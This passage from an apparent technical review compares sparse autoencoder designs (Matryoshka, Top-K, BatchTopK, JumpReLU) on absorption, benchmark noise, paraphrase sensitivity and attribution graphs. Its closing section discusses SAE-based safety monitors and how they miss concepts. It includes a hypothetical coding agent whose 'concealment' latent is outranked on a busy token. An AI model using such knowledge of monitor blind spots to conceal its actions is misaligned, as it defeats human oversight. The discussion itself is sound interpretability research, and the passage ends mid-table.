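Chanin and colleagues tested this on a parent concept with three children, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The only inner prefix held a single latent, and training started from the correct dictionary. With a weight of β = 0.25 on that prefix, the two effects almost cancelled. When the children's frequencies were 2%, 20% and 50% instead, no single weight worked for all three. At the best value, 0.17, the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly suppressed by the rarest. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but did not try it.

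On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, did better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and the removal of single concepts, while absorption stayed low. On a related test of removing a misleading association, such as the one between gender and profession, larger multiples did better, and the researchers could not explain why.

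Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and decided against them. They weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, which improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption. The two results may be compatible. With the five groups they normally use, their rule would give the smallest prefix only a seventeenth of the largest one's weight, a much steeper reduction. Their smallest prefix was also 16 times as large as the one Chanin and colleagues used, so it probably hedged less and had less to gain.

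### Prefix sizes, training runs and concepts with two parents

Ending a prefix at latent 2,048 is an arbitrary choice, because nothing in a language model limits its general concepts to that number. When Bussmann and colleagues varied the number of prefixes, three gave better predictions than five but more absorption. Ten reduced absorption slightly but made predictions and automated interpretability scores worse. Drawing the prefix sizes at random during training gave results similar to or slightly worse than fixing them. They conclude that the exact number of prefixes is not critical, so the benefit does not depend on one lucky choice, but these results do not show that a prefix corresponds to a level of meaning.

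*SAE++* (2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that nesting keeps broad concepts intact. It treats each prefix as a linear subspace that contains all the smaller ones. The error at each level depends on how much of the activation that level's subspace captures, and this subspace may differ from the one spanned by the level's concepts. In this linear case, the summed loss is lowest when the prefixes add directions in order of decreasing variance. A direction can have high variance because its concept is strong rather than general. Real Matryoshka SAEs select sparse latents, so the linear case shows only the effect of the nested loss by itself.

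Latents also differ between training runs, even with nesting. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to extract a stable core of latents. After each run, they estimate how much each latent in the smallest prefix affects the language model's next-token loss, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. They then copy the encoder directions of these latents into a new SAE, freeze them and train everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections, and SAEs trained with this core improved on several benchmark measures.

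The core is useful for anyone who wants the same latents in SAEs with different budgets. But each round starts with the directions chosen in the previous one, so their survival does not show that independent runs would produce them. In the main version, the core latents are also exempt from the budget, so up to 197 of them can be active on a token in addition to those BatchTopK selects. This makes L0 harder to compare with that of other SAEs.

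Many concepts do not fit into a single tree. When Bussmann and colleagues traced related latents across ordinary SAEs of increasing size, they found that some specific latents had several broader parents, though their diagrams show only the closest one for simplicity. A Matryoshka SAE can handle such cases because a prefix may contain any number of broad latents that are active together with a later one.

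The Tree SAE and the H-SAE are less flexible because each specific latent has at most one parent. Muchane and colleagues found a latent for "Stanford" under a broad latent for the Bay Area. Stanford is also a university, so an H-SAE would need a second "Stanford" latent under "university" to capture that. In a Tree SAE, a "Stanford" latent with "Bay Area" as its parent could not activate in a text about universities unless "Bay Area" was also active. Cao and colleagues suggest replacing this strict rule with a softer one, mainly to reduce the number of dead latents. That could also help with concepts that have two parents, but it would no longer guarantee that the broad latent is active whenever the specific one is.

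## Which design does best when average budgets are matched?

At most matched budgets, Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption, and Top-K and BatchTopK are close to tied. The size of the budget matters more than whether it can vary between tokens. However, most of the evidence is benchmark scores, and several of these are too noisy to distinguish designs that perform similarly.

### What the benchmark measures

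*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests that later comparisons have drawn on. One is loss recovered, which the first section described. Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as professions, languages and topics, and its main score allows only one latent per task. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will. The unlearning test forces latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values and checks whether the model gets worse at that subject but not at others. RAVEL, described earlier, copies selected latent values from one entity to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to try to change one fact about the second.

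The absorption score is a graded version of the metric described earlier. A linear probe supplies the direction for a first letter, such as "starts with S". If the letter's main latents supply an amount M of that direction on a token, and other active latents supply an amount A, then

absorption = A / (A + M)

This applies only where M is less than the amount in the activation, and otherwise the score is zero. For example, if the activation contains 10 units of the direction, the main latent supplies 6, and other latents supply 3, then the score is 3/9, or 0.33. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. By default, every other latent with any positive overlap, however small, counts towards A, so some of A can come from latents with no special connection to the letter.

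The last two tests measure whether an SAE keeps concepts apart. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe that learned to recognise a profession from biased data, in which profession and gender always went together. The test sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

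If accuracy rises from 60% to 67% and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, SCR is 0.2. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a separate probe for each of several classes, then removes the latents that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. Both scores depend on how many latents the test removes.

### Four designs at five budgets

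Stępień and colleagues compared SoftSAE, which predicts a budget for each token, with three other designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Every SAE had 16,384 latents. The absorption scores were:

| Design | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 80 | k = 160 | k = 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.255 | 0.275 | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| BatchTopK | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| Matryoshka | 0.105 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.110 |
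| SoftSAE | 0.299 | 0.226 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

Comparing Top-K with BatchTopK is the cleanest test of adaptivity, because they differ mainly in whether the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Top-K had less absorption at budgets of 20, 160 and 320, and BatchTopK had less at 40 and 80. Averaged over all five budgets, absorption was 0.159 for Top-K and 0.167 for BatchTopK. The two never differed by more than 0.062 at the same budget, whereas raising k from 20 to 160 lowered absorption by 0.195 for Top-K and 0.253 for BatchTopK.

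Nesting also had a large effect. The Matryoshka SAE uses a shared threshold like BatchTopK's, yet with a budget of 20 it had slightly less absorption than BatchTopK with a budget of 80. At k = 320, however, its absorption score rose from 0.004 to 0.110, the highest of the four. That could be one bad training run, since Stępień and colleagues report a single value for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars. But Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead above an L0 of 200, so the reversal may be partly real.

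SoftSAE had less absorption than BatchTopK at all five budgets and less than Top-K at four. If SoftSAE and BatchTopK were equally good and the runs independent, the chance of SoftSAE beating BatchTopK at all five budgets would be 1 in 32. This is encouraging for learned budgets, but SoftSAE also trains with soft weights on its latents, which may explain part of the improvement. SoftSAE explained about one percentage point less variance than BatchTopK.

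The other measures also depended more on budget size and nesting than on adaptivity. The share of variance explained by Top-K and BatchTopK differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at every budget. Matryoshka explained 1.2 to 1.4 points less than BatchTopK, and each doubling of k added 2.2 to 2.9 points for Top-K. At k = 20, Top-K averaged 3.04 main latents per letter, BatchTopK 2.88, SoftSAE 2.38 and Matryoshka 1.12. From k = 80 onwards, all four designs averaged between 1.00 and 1.31, so a larger budget removed most of the splitting. An average of 1.04, for example, means that only one of the 26 letters had a second main latent.

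SCR and TPP both measure disentanglement. Matryoshka had clearly the best SCR with two latents removed, scoring 0.178 to 0.210, while Top-K and BatchTopK scored between 0.098 and 0.145. TPP with ten latents removed was below 0.1 for every design up to k = 160. At k = 320, it was 0.250 for SoftSAE, 0.178 for Matryoshka, 0.174 for Top-K and 0.062 for BatchTopK.

### Equal k is not quite equal L0

Designs set to the same k can still differ slightly in how many latents are active, because only Top-K enforces k on new texts. On Gemma, the adaptive designs used fewer latents than k. At k = 320, BatchTopK averaged 302 and Matryoshka 297. At k = 20, SoftSAE averaged 18.

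These shortfalls are too small to change the absorption results much. At k = 20, for example, BatchTopK had 2.7% fewer active latents than Top-K. Doubling its budget lowered absorption by 0.050, so making up the 2.7% would lower it by about 0.002, compared with a gap of 0.062. The shortfalls do obscure a small reconstruction advantage for BatchTopK. At k = 80, both designs explained 88.2% of the variance, but BatchTopK used an average of 75.6 latents. With 80, it would probably have explained about 0.2 points more.

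On CLIP, the image model, Stępień and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. At k = 140, BatchTopK averaged 152.8 active latents. It explained 94.3% of the variance, compared with 93.3% for Top-K at the same k. Interpolating linearly between Top-K's results at k = 140 and k = 180 gives 94.0% at an L0 of 152.8, so about 0.7 of BatchTopK's 1.0-point advantage comes from using more latents. A fair comparison therefore has to plot results against measured L0.

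### A larger comparison

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, including ReLU, Top-K, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They trained the SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE.

For the widest SAEs on Gemma at L0s below 100, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered, followed by Top-K and then JumpReLU, with Matryoshka further down and ReLU last. At L0s between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal. An adaptive budget therefore helps reconstruction mainly when the budget is small.

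Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight tests at L0s between 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their advantage grew with dictionary size. Absorption got worse in every design as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-160M, however, Matryoshka SAEs did not do better on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work.

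The best L0 also depended on the test. Automated interpretability scores were often best at small L0s, while sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes best at intermediate ones. Absorption, RAVEL and TPP results improved with larger L0s, and those for RAVEL and TPP were best above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also found that ReLU SAEs, the weakest at reconstruction, had the best single-latent probing scores at L0s above 200. Someone could therefore put almost any of these designs ahead by choosing a suitable test and L0.

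### How much of a difference is noise?

Chanin ran each test five times per SAE with different random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance. One of these SAEs had the same number of latents as those of Stępień and colleagues and came from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The standard deviation was 0.004 for SCR with two latents removed and 0.015 for TPP with ten. If two SAEs are tested once each, the gap between their scores has to exceed about 3.9 standard deviations to be reliable at the usual 95% level, which is about 0.016 for SCR and 0.059 for TPP.

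By this standard, Top-K and BatchTopK are indistinguishable on SCR at every budget, with a largest gap of 0.016. Matryoshka's lead over both is at least 0.065, far larger than the noise. On TPP, no gap between any two designs reached 0.059 until k = 320. At that budget, Top-K led BatchTopK by 0.112, but each design was trained only once, so the gap could still come from the starting weights rather than the design.

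Even a repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested SCR and TPP on synthetic data by checking how well each score correlated with how closely the dictionaries matched the true concepts. TPP with ten latents removed had a correlation of −0.03. SCR with ten removed had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, the correlation fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. On Gemma, both scores with 500 removed got worse as training went on. Chanin advises against using either test to evaluate SAEs, so two of Matryoshka's five wins are weaker evidence.

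Some tests measure only when an SAE's latents activate, not which directions they write. When Chanin shuffled the dictionary directions of a trained SAE, each latent was still active on the same tokens but wrote the wrong direction. The score for sparse probing with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score did not change, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The first two results are harmless if someone wants to use latents only as detectors, but if they want to use latents to edit a model's behaviour, those two tests would miss a complete failure.

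The most reliable test Chanin examined was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, where a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 is large enough to be meaningful. Chanin left absorption out of the audit, considering it a test for one specific fault rather than a measure of overall quality. Its noise level is therefore unknown, even though the designs differ on it more than on almost any other measure.

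### Tests with known answers

Synthetic data lets researchers check a ranking of designs against the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on their 16,384-concept benchmark at seven matched L0s, with five random seeds for each. They paired every latent with a different concept and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also measured each latent's F1 as a detector of its closest concept.

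Despite poor reconstruction, Matryoshka did best on both measures except at the lowest L0s, where many of its latents were almost never active. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical results at L0s of 20 and 25. For most designs, the results varied so little between seeds that the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking also held when the researchers changed how strongly concepts correlate, how often they occur or how deep the hierarchy goes. But about two-thirds of the concepts belong to trees, the kind of structure nesting is meant for. The benchmark paper also did not test Top-K.

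Korznikov and colleagues ran Top-K on the same data, along with three of the other designs, and got the opposite order:

| Design | Concept match, k = 20 | Concept match, k = 100 | Variance explained, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.644 | 0.825 | 90% |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 84% |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 80% |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 77% |

The concept match here is the average cosine similarity between each true concept and its closest latent. Unlike Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's pairing, it allows several concepts to share one latent. That difference alone seems unlikely to move a design from last place to first.

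Training is a more likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for this data and gave each Matryoshka prefix its own loss for reviving dead latents, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic experiment. The reconstruction results also suggest that some of their SAEs trained badly. BatchTopK explained 10 points less variance than Top-K at k = 20, whereas on Gemma the two were never more than 0.3 points apart. A more flexible selection rule should not reduce explained variance that much by itself. The two studies' rankings may therefore reflect training recipes as much as designs, and Top-K's advantage could be that it is harder to train badly.

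Matched budgets are essential for this kind of test, as the "diffuse phase" study by Plascencia, described earlier, illustrates. Without nesting, each input held 8 of 256 concepts on average, but the trained SAEs had about 123 active latents even at the strongest penalty. In the best setting, only 4.6% of the concepts, on average, had a closely matching latent, and doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing. The study doesn't compare the newer designs, because all its SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty. But it does give a reason to report measured L0 alongside reconstruction quality, since the reconstructions were nearly perfect even when the SAEs had 15 times too many active latents.

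### Half-random SAEs as a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score when training is not free to choose its latents. They fixed either the dictionary directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a softer version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

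| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. Their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat overstated. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

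The softer baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any concept perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore align every latent substantially with a concept. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits similarity to a perpendicular concept to 0.31, the RAVEL score was still 0.681. Such alignment is a less convincing explanation for this stricter result, though directions that could not move at all scored only 0.554.

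The spread between seeds is the more serious problem for comparing designs. Trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.721 on probing and trained JumpReLU SAEs 0.704, with standard deviations of about 0.03. A JumpReLU SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.702. So at this layer, the probing test doesn't distinguish BatchTopK from JumpReLU, or a trained JumpReLU dictionary from a random one. On layer 19, trained SAEs had a clearer lead over the baselines (0.81 compared with 0.76 or less), but the two designs were still within 0.01 of each other.

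Korznikov and colleagues ran the same check on Top-K and found that its half-random versions were also competitive. They infer that Top-K's strong recovery of synthetic concepts is an artifact of the simplified data. But a test that barely separates trained directions from random ones would also miss a real difference in recovery, so the result does not show whether Top-K finds more of a language model's concepts than BatchTopK does.

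No one appears to have run the random baselines on absorption. Matryoshka's advantage there is still fairly certain, because SAEs trained separately by Bussmann and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues, and Stępień and colleagues all show it by a wide margin at moderate budgets. The order of Top-K and BatchTopK is less certain, because it changes with k in the only table that gives absorption for both at five budgets. Settling it would take several training runs of each design at the same measured L0.

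## Do rare concepts survive small changes in wording?

In Top-K SAEs, latents for less common concepts often switch off when someone rewords a text, and a larger budget seems to make this worse. A broader study found that a larger budget had the opposite effect, though it used a different test. Both tests measure feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on one text stays active on a close variant of it. The benchmarks in the previous section barely cover sensitivity, because a latent can respond only to clear examples of a concept and still miss many rewordings of them.

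### Testing a latent on new examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test each latent in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent, from a sample of two million tokens.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share their common traits.
3. Run ten new texts through the language model and the SAE.
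4. Count the share of new texts on which the latent is active.

The method does not use a written description of the latent's meaning. When Tian and colleagues added automatically generated descriptions to the prompt, fewer of the new texts activated the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

In a JumpReLU SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most latents scored well on the test, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Absorption is one possible cause, since a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short" has low sensitivity by definition.

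Most failures came from the latent, not from new texts that imitated its real examples poorly. Human raters judged 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 were slightly more sensitive. Both trends held after the researchers adjusted for how often latents were active. They also appeared, with more noise, across seven SAE designs, including Top-K, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

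### A larger k, and fewer latents that survive

In a 2026 factorial experiment, researchers trained Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 Small at different combinations of width and budget to separate their effects. They had GPT-4o paraphrase ordinary texts using different words and sentence structure, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and recorded which latents stayed active. For rare latents, sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128, while width had little effect.

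Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction would have favored the ones whose rare latents were least stable. The sensitivity of common latents hardly fell, and was 0.96 in SAEs with 12,288 latents and k = 128.

The researchers explain the loss by a latent's margin, its distance from the cutoff. For a selected latent with score s, the margin is

m = s − (highest score that missed selection)

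In the earlier example with k = 2, token C had scores of 4, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so its second latent had a margin of 1 over the third. Token A had scores of 9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so its second latent had a margin of 0.1. If a paraphrase moves each score by up to 0.2, the third latent may replace A's second, while C keeps the same two.

The margin on the original text predicted well which latents would drop out. The table gives results for five of eight equally large groups of latents at k = 128:

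| Margin on the original text | Average rank on the original text | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 120 | 94% |
| 0.34–0.56 | 88 | 83% |
| 0.88–1.31 | 56 | 45% |
| 2.1–4.5 | 26 | 8% |
| Above 4.5 | 10 | 0.6% |

The pattern also held in six other layers, where the margin separated lost latents from surviving ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

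A larger k selects latents further down the ranking, where scores are closer together. In SAEs with 3,072 latents and k = 32, the last selected score and the first rejected one were less than 0.01 apart on 10% of texts. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, this happened on 54%. Rare latents are affected most because more of their activations fall in this part of the ranking.

### Outranked, or no longer positive

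A latent in a Top-K SAE can drop out in two ways. Enough other latents may score higher that it is no longer among the k highest, or its own score may fall to zero or below, in which case the ReLU switches it off whatever its rank.

The average ranks suggest that many losses were of the second kind. Among latents with margins between 0.56 and 0.88, 68% dropped out, but the group's average rank only fell from 72 to 99, still inside the top 128. If the survivors had stayed near rank 72, the lost latents would have averaged about rank 112, too high in the ranking for most of them to have been outranked.

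In the GPT-2 experiment, a substantial share of the latents that left the top 128 already had a non-positive score on the original text. This suggests that the budget exceeded the number of positive scores on many texts, which Gao and colleagues had found to be rare at reasonable values of k. The latents with non-positive scores had never been active, and the sensitivity figures for rare latents exclude them. But the examples of rare latents falling just below the cutoff come from all the latents that left the top 128, so not every example shows the loss of an active latent.

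The selection boundary may still explain most of the instability, if we count the boundary at zero as part of it. Competition between latents explains less of the instability than the name Top-K suggests.

### Training the ranking to hold

The same researchers developed a repair that trains latents to keep their rank when the wording changes. Each training step adds the following to the usual reconstruction loss:

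1. Take a text and its paraphrase, and list the latents active on the original.
2. On the paraphrase, find the R latents ranked just below the cutoff and combine their scores into a smooth average B, which gives more weight to the highest.
3. For each latent on the list, add a penalty if its score s′ on the paraphrase is not above B by at least γ:

penalty = λ · max(0, γ − (s′ − B))

They chose R = 8 and λ = 0.004 on one set of texts, with γ = 0.01, and then tested the result on another. Averaged over five training runs, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points. Reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888, and the number of live latents hardly changed. On the first set, all 16 combinations of R and λ they tried raised the sensitivity of rare latents, by 4.9 to 12.3 points.

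Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff halved the share of texts with a crowded cutoff, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive. The fix that worked changed which latents ended up above the cutoff, while leaving the cutoff as crowded as before.

However, much of the gain may come from latents being active more often in general. In a separate comparison, the repair raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. The gap between the two shares, which shows how specifically a latent follows its own text, grew by only about one point. The effect also varies by model. The repair added 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.93, and subtracted 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B, a change within the variation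 between runs.

### Why the two studies disagree about budget

Part of the disagreement comes from how the texts are varied. Tian and colleagues keep whatever activates the latent and vary the rest, whereas the paraphrases in the GPT-2 experiment keep the overall meaning and change the words. A latent for the word "rally" should switch off when a paraphrase replaces "rally" with "gathering", but this counts as a failure in the GPT-2 experiment. If a larger budget allows more latents that respond to exact wording, measured sensitivity would fall even if every latent worked correctly.

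The GPT-2 experiment also averages the activations of up to 64 tokens into one vector before applying the SAE, although the SAE was trained to reconstruct single-token activations. A concept present on one token in 40 keeps only a fortieth of its strength in the average, alongside dozens of other concepts from the text. More concepts therefore probably compete near the cutoff than would for a single token. Averaging is also consistent with the finding that latents active on at most 5% of tokens were active on 45% of unrelated paraphrases. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many latents are needed to represent a single token.

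"Rare" also has an unusual meaning here, covering latents active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Tian and colleagues include latents active on as few as 15 of two million tokens, which is more than 600 times rarer than the 0.5% cutoff. In the SAEs with 12,288 latents, about three-quarters of live latents fell outside all three frequency groups, presumably because they were active on less than 0.5% of activations. A concept that appears once in 10,000 tokens would not affect the averages. Tian and colleagues do not settle the question for very rare concepts either, because they exclude latents with fewer than 15 examples and latents that stop responding when their examples are shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in their widest SAEs.

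Changing k also changes which latents count as rare. The average latent is active on a share of tokens equal to k divided by the number of latents. With 12,288 latents, that share is 0.26% at k = 32 and 1.04% at k = 128, so the latents in the 0.5% to 5% group are unusually frequent at k = 32 but typical at k = 128. This may account for some of the decline, but probably not all of it, because widening the dictionary lowers the average share, whereas raising k increases it, and width hardly mattered.

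Training was also short. The SAEs trained for at most 20,000 steps of 256 activations, or about 5 million in total, drawn from a store of 10 million. The SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 500 million tokens. Results were still changing as the store grew. At k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents was 0.79 with a store of 200,000 activations, 0.75 with one million and 0.59 with 10 million. With one million, the next group up in frequency had a sensitivity of 0.66, lower than that of the rare latents, so rarity is not always what makes a latent fragile.

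Despite these limits, there is good evidence that a larger k can make some latents in a Top-K SAE less stable, but not enough to recommend a small k in general. A smaller budget also has the drawback of mixing correlated concepts.

### Thresholds have a boundary but no contest

Under JumpReLU, a latent's margin is its score minus its own threshold, so it drops out only when its own score falls. BatchTopK works the same way after training, but with one threshold for all latents. Suppose a paraphrase raises the third score on token C from 0.5 to 1.6 and changes nothing else. Top-K with k = 2 now drops the second latent, whose score is still 1.5, while a threshold of 1 keeps it. If the paraphrase instead weakens the whole activation, a threshold can drop latents that Top-K keeps, as with token B at half strength.

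Threshold rules should therefore be more stable when a paraphrase brings in extra concepts, and less stable when it changes activation strength. The factorial experiment did not measure which of these happens more often, because it varied k only in Top-K SAEs.

The researchers tested one public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with an average L0 of about 67. After a paraphrase, 62% of the latents closest to their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. Across all groups, about 24% dropped out, compared with 51% for a Top-K SAE on GPT-2 Small. The two SAEs differ in language model, budget and amount of training, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the selection rules. The JumpReLU result does show that small changes in wording can push latents below their thresholds even when latents aren't competing for a fixed number of places. A fix for JumpReLU would need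 to keep scores above their thresholds instead of preserving their order.

Changes in the set of active latents are also a poor guide to changes in meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared words by how many active latents they shared, mainly on the small model Gemma 3 270M. This overlap had almost no correlation with people's judgments of how typical an item is of its category, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper proposes checking the score before selection when a latent disappears after an adjective is added to a noun. A score near zero suggests that the latent is weakly aligned with the activation, while a strongly negative score suggests that the new context suppressed it. The same check would help interpret the loss of latents after a paraphrase.

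### Explanations built from selected latents

Instability near the cutoff also affects attribution graphs, which researchers use to trace how latents at one layer influence those at the next. An attribution graph uses derivatives to predict how altering a latent changes the scores at the next layer. It applies these changes only to the latents that were already active, which treats the set of active latents as fixed.

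Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on five public pairs of Top-K SAEs for small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5%. A ReLU latent grows gradually from zero, whereas a Top-K latent jumps from zero to about the cutoff.

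Li proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to all scores and applies Top-K again. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, the margin graph reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. On the ReLU pair, the ordinary graph's error was already 0.075.

Better predictions of the latents did not give better predictions of the language model's output. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form, as in "the keys are". The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

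Swapping latents can change the reconstruction a lot even when the activation has barely moved. If the cutoff is 1 and one latent replaces another whose direction is perpendicular to it, the reconstruction moves by √2, or about 1.4, however small the change that caused the swap. In the Top-K SAEs, the entering and leaving latents typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation. The part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed. A latent that appears or disappears near the cutoff may therefore reflect a new description of nearly the same activation rather than a change in what the model represents.

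Latents just below the cutoff also matter when researchers compare SAEs. Li trained several SAEs from different random starting points and rebuilt the graph of one from the latents of another. This recovered 85% of the graph when all of the second SAE's latents could contribute, but 47% when only its active ones could. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents nearest the cutoff closed 73% of that gap, while adding back a random tenth closed 11%. Li defines the same margin for JumpReLU but did not measure it there. A JumpReLU latent also jumps from zero to its threshold when it becomes active, so attribution graphs for those SAEs may have a similar problem.

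## Which assumption best serves the detection of safety-relevant concepts?

When researchers can name a concept and collect labelled examples of it, an ordinary probe on the activations usually detects it better than an SAE does, and needs no sparsity budget. The case for SAEs is stronger when the goal is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. For that task, a budget that varies between tokens seems better than a fixed one, though the size of the average budget probably matters more. The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers who tested SAEs on harmful intent and deception compared them with ordinary probes but did not compare Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU on those concepts.

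### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) divides the uses of SAEs by whether the concept is an input or an output. A monitor that checks prompts for harmful intent starts with the concept and looks for texts that contain it. An auditor who wants to know why a model deleted a file starts with the behaviour and looks for concepts that might explain it. An unknown concept, in this sense, can be a familiar one whose relevance nobody had guessed. For example, a researcher may understand "surprise" without having guessed that it predicts which headlines people click.

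Occasional misses are a bigger problem for monitoring than for auditing. A monitor has to work on each text, so a latent that misses a third of harmful prompts makes a poor monitor. An auditor can often pool evidence from many tokens. If a latent survives selection on only 30% of the tokens where its concept is present, and the misses are independent, it still has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten such tokens. But some misses are systematic. If training left the latent inactive on a whole class of cases, examining more tokens from that class does not help.

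### Four ways to miss a concept

In a Top-K SAE, a latent for concealment may be pushed out of the top k on a busy token if enough other latents score higher. After training, BatchTopK and JumpReLU compare each latent's score with a threshold, so other latents can't push it out, but its own score may still be too low. Absorption can also keep the latent inactive, for example if a more specific latent for deleting log files includes the concealment direction. An SAE trained with too small a budget may also have mixed concealment with a concept that often accompanies it, such as computer security. The latent would then be active on ordinary security work and give a distorted reading of concealment elsewhere.

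| Failure | Choices that raise the risk | Choices that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Outranked on a busy token | Top-K with a small k | A larger k, or a threshold |
| Below the threshold | A small average budget, one threshold for all latents | A larger average budget, separate thresholds |
| Silent through absorption | A tight budget, a wide flat dictionary | Nested prefixes, a larger budget |
| Mixed with correlated concepts | Too small an average budget, too few latents | An average near the right value, more latents |

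A larger budget helps with every failure in the table, up to a point. It also activates latents on more tokens where their concepts are absent, and a budget far above the right value can bring mixing back. A latent is outranked or falls below a threshold while the SAE processes a text, but absorption and mixing happen during training, so changing the selection rule afterward can't undo them.

### A latent in 35th place

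Suppose a coding agent is editing a configuration file, and one token represents concepts about the programming language, the file, the task and the user's instructions. The concealment latent scores 2.4 on this token and ranks 35th. On a later token with fewer strongly active latents, it scores only 1.2 but ranks ninth.

| Token | Score | Rank | Top-K, k = 32 | Threshold of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
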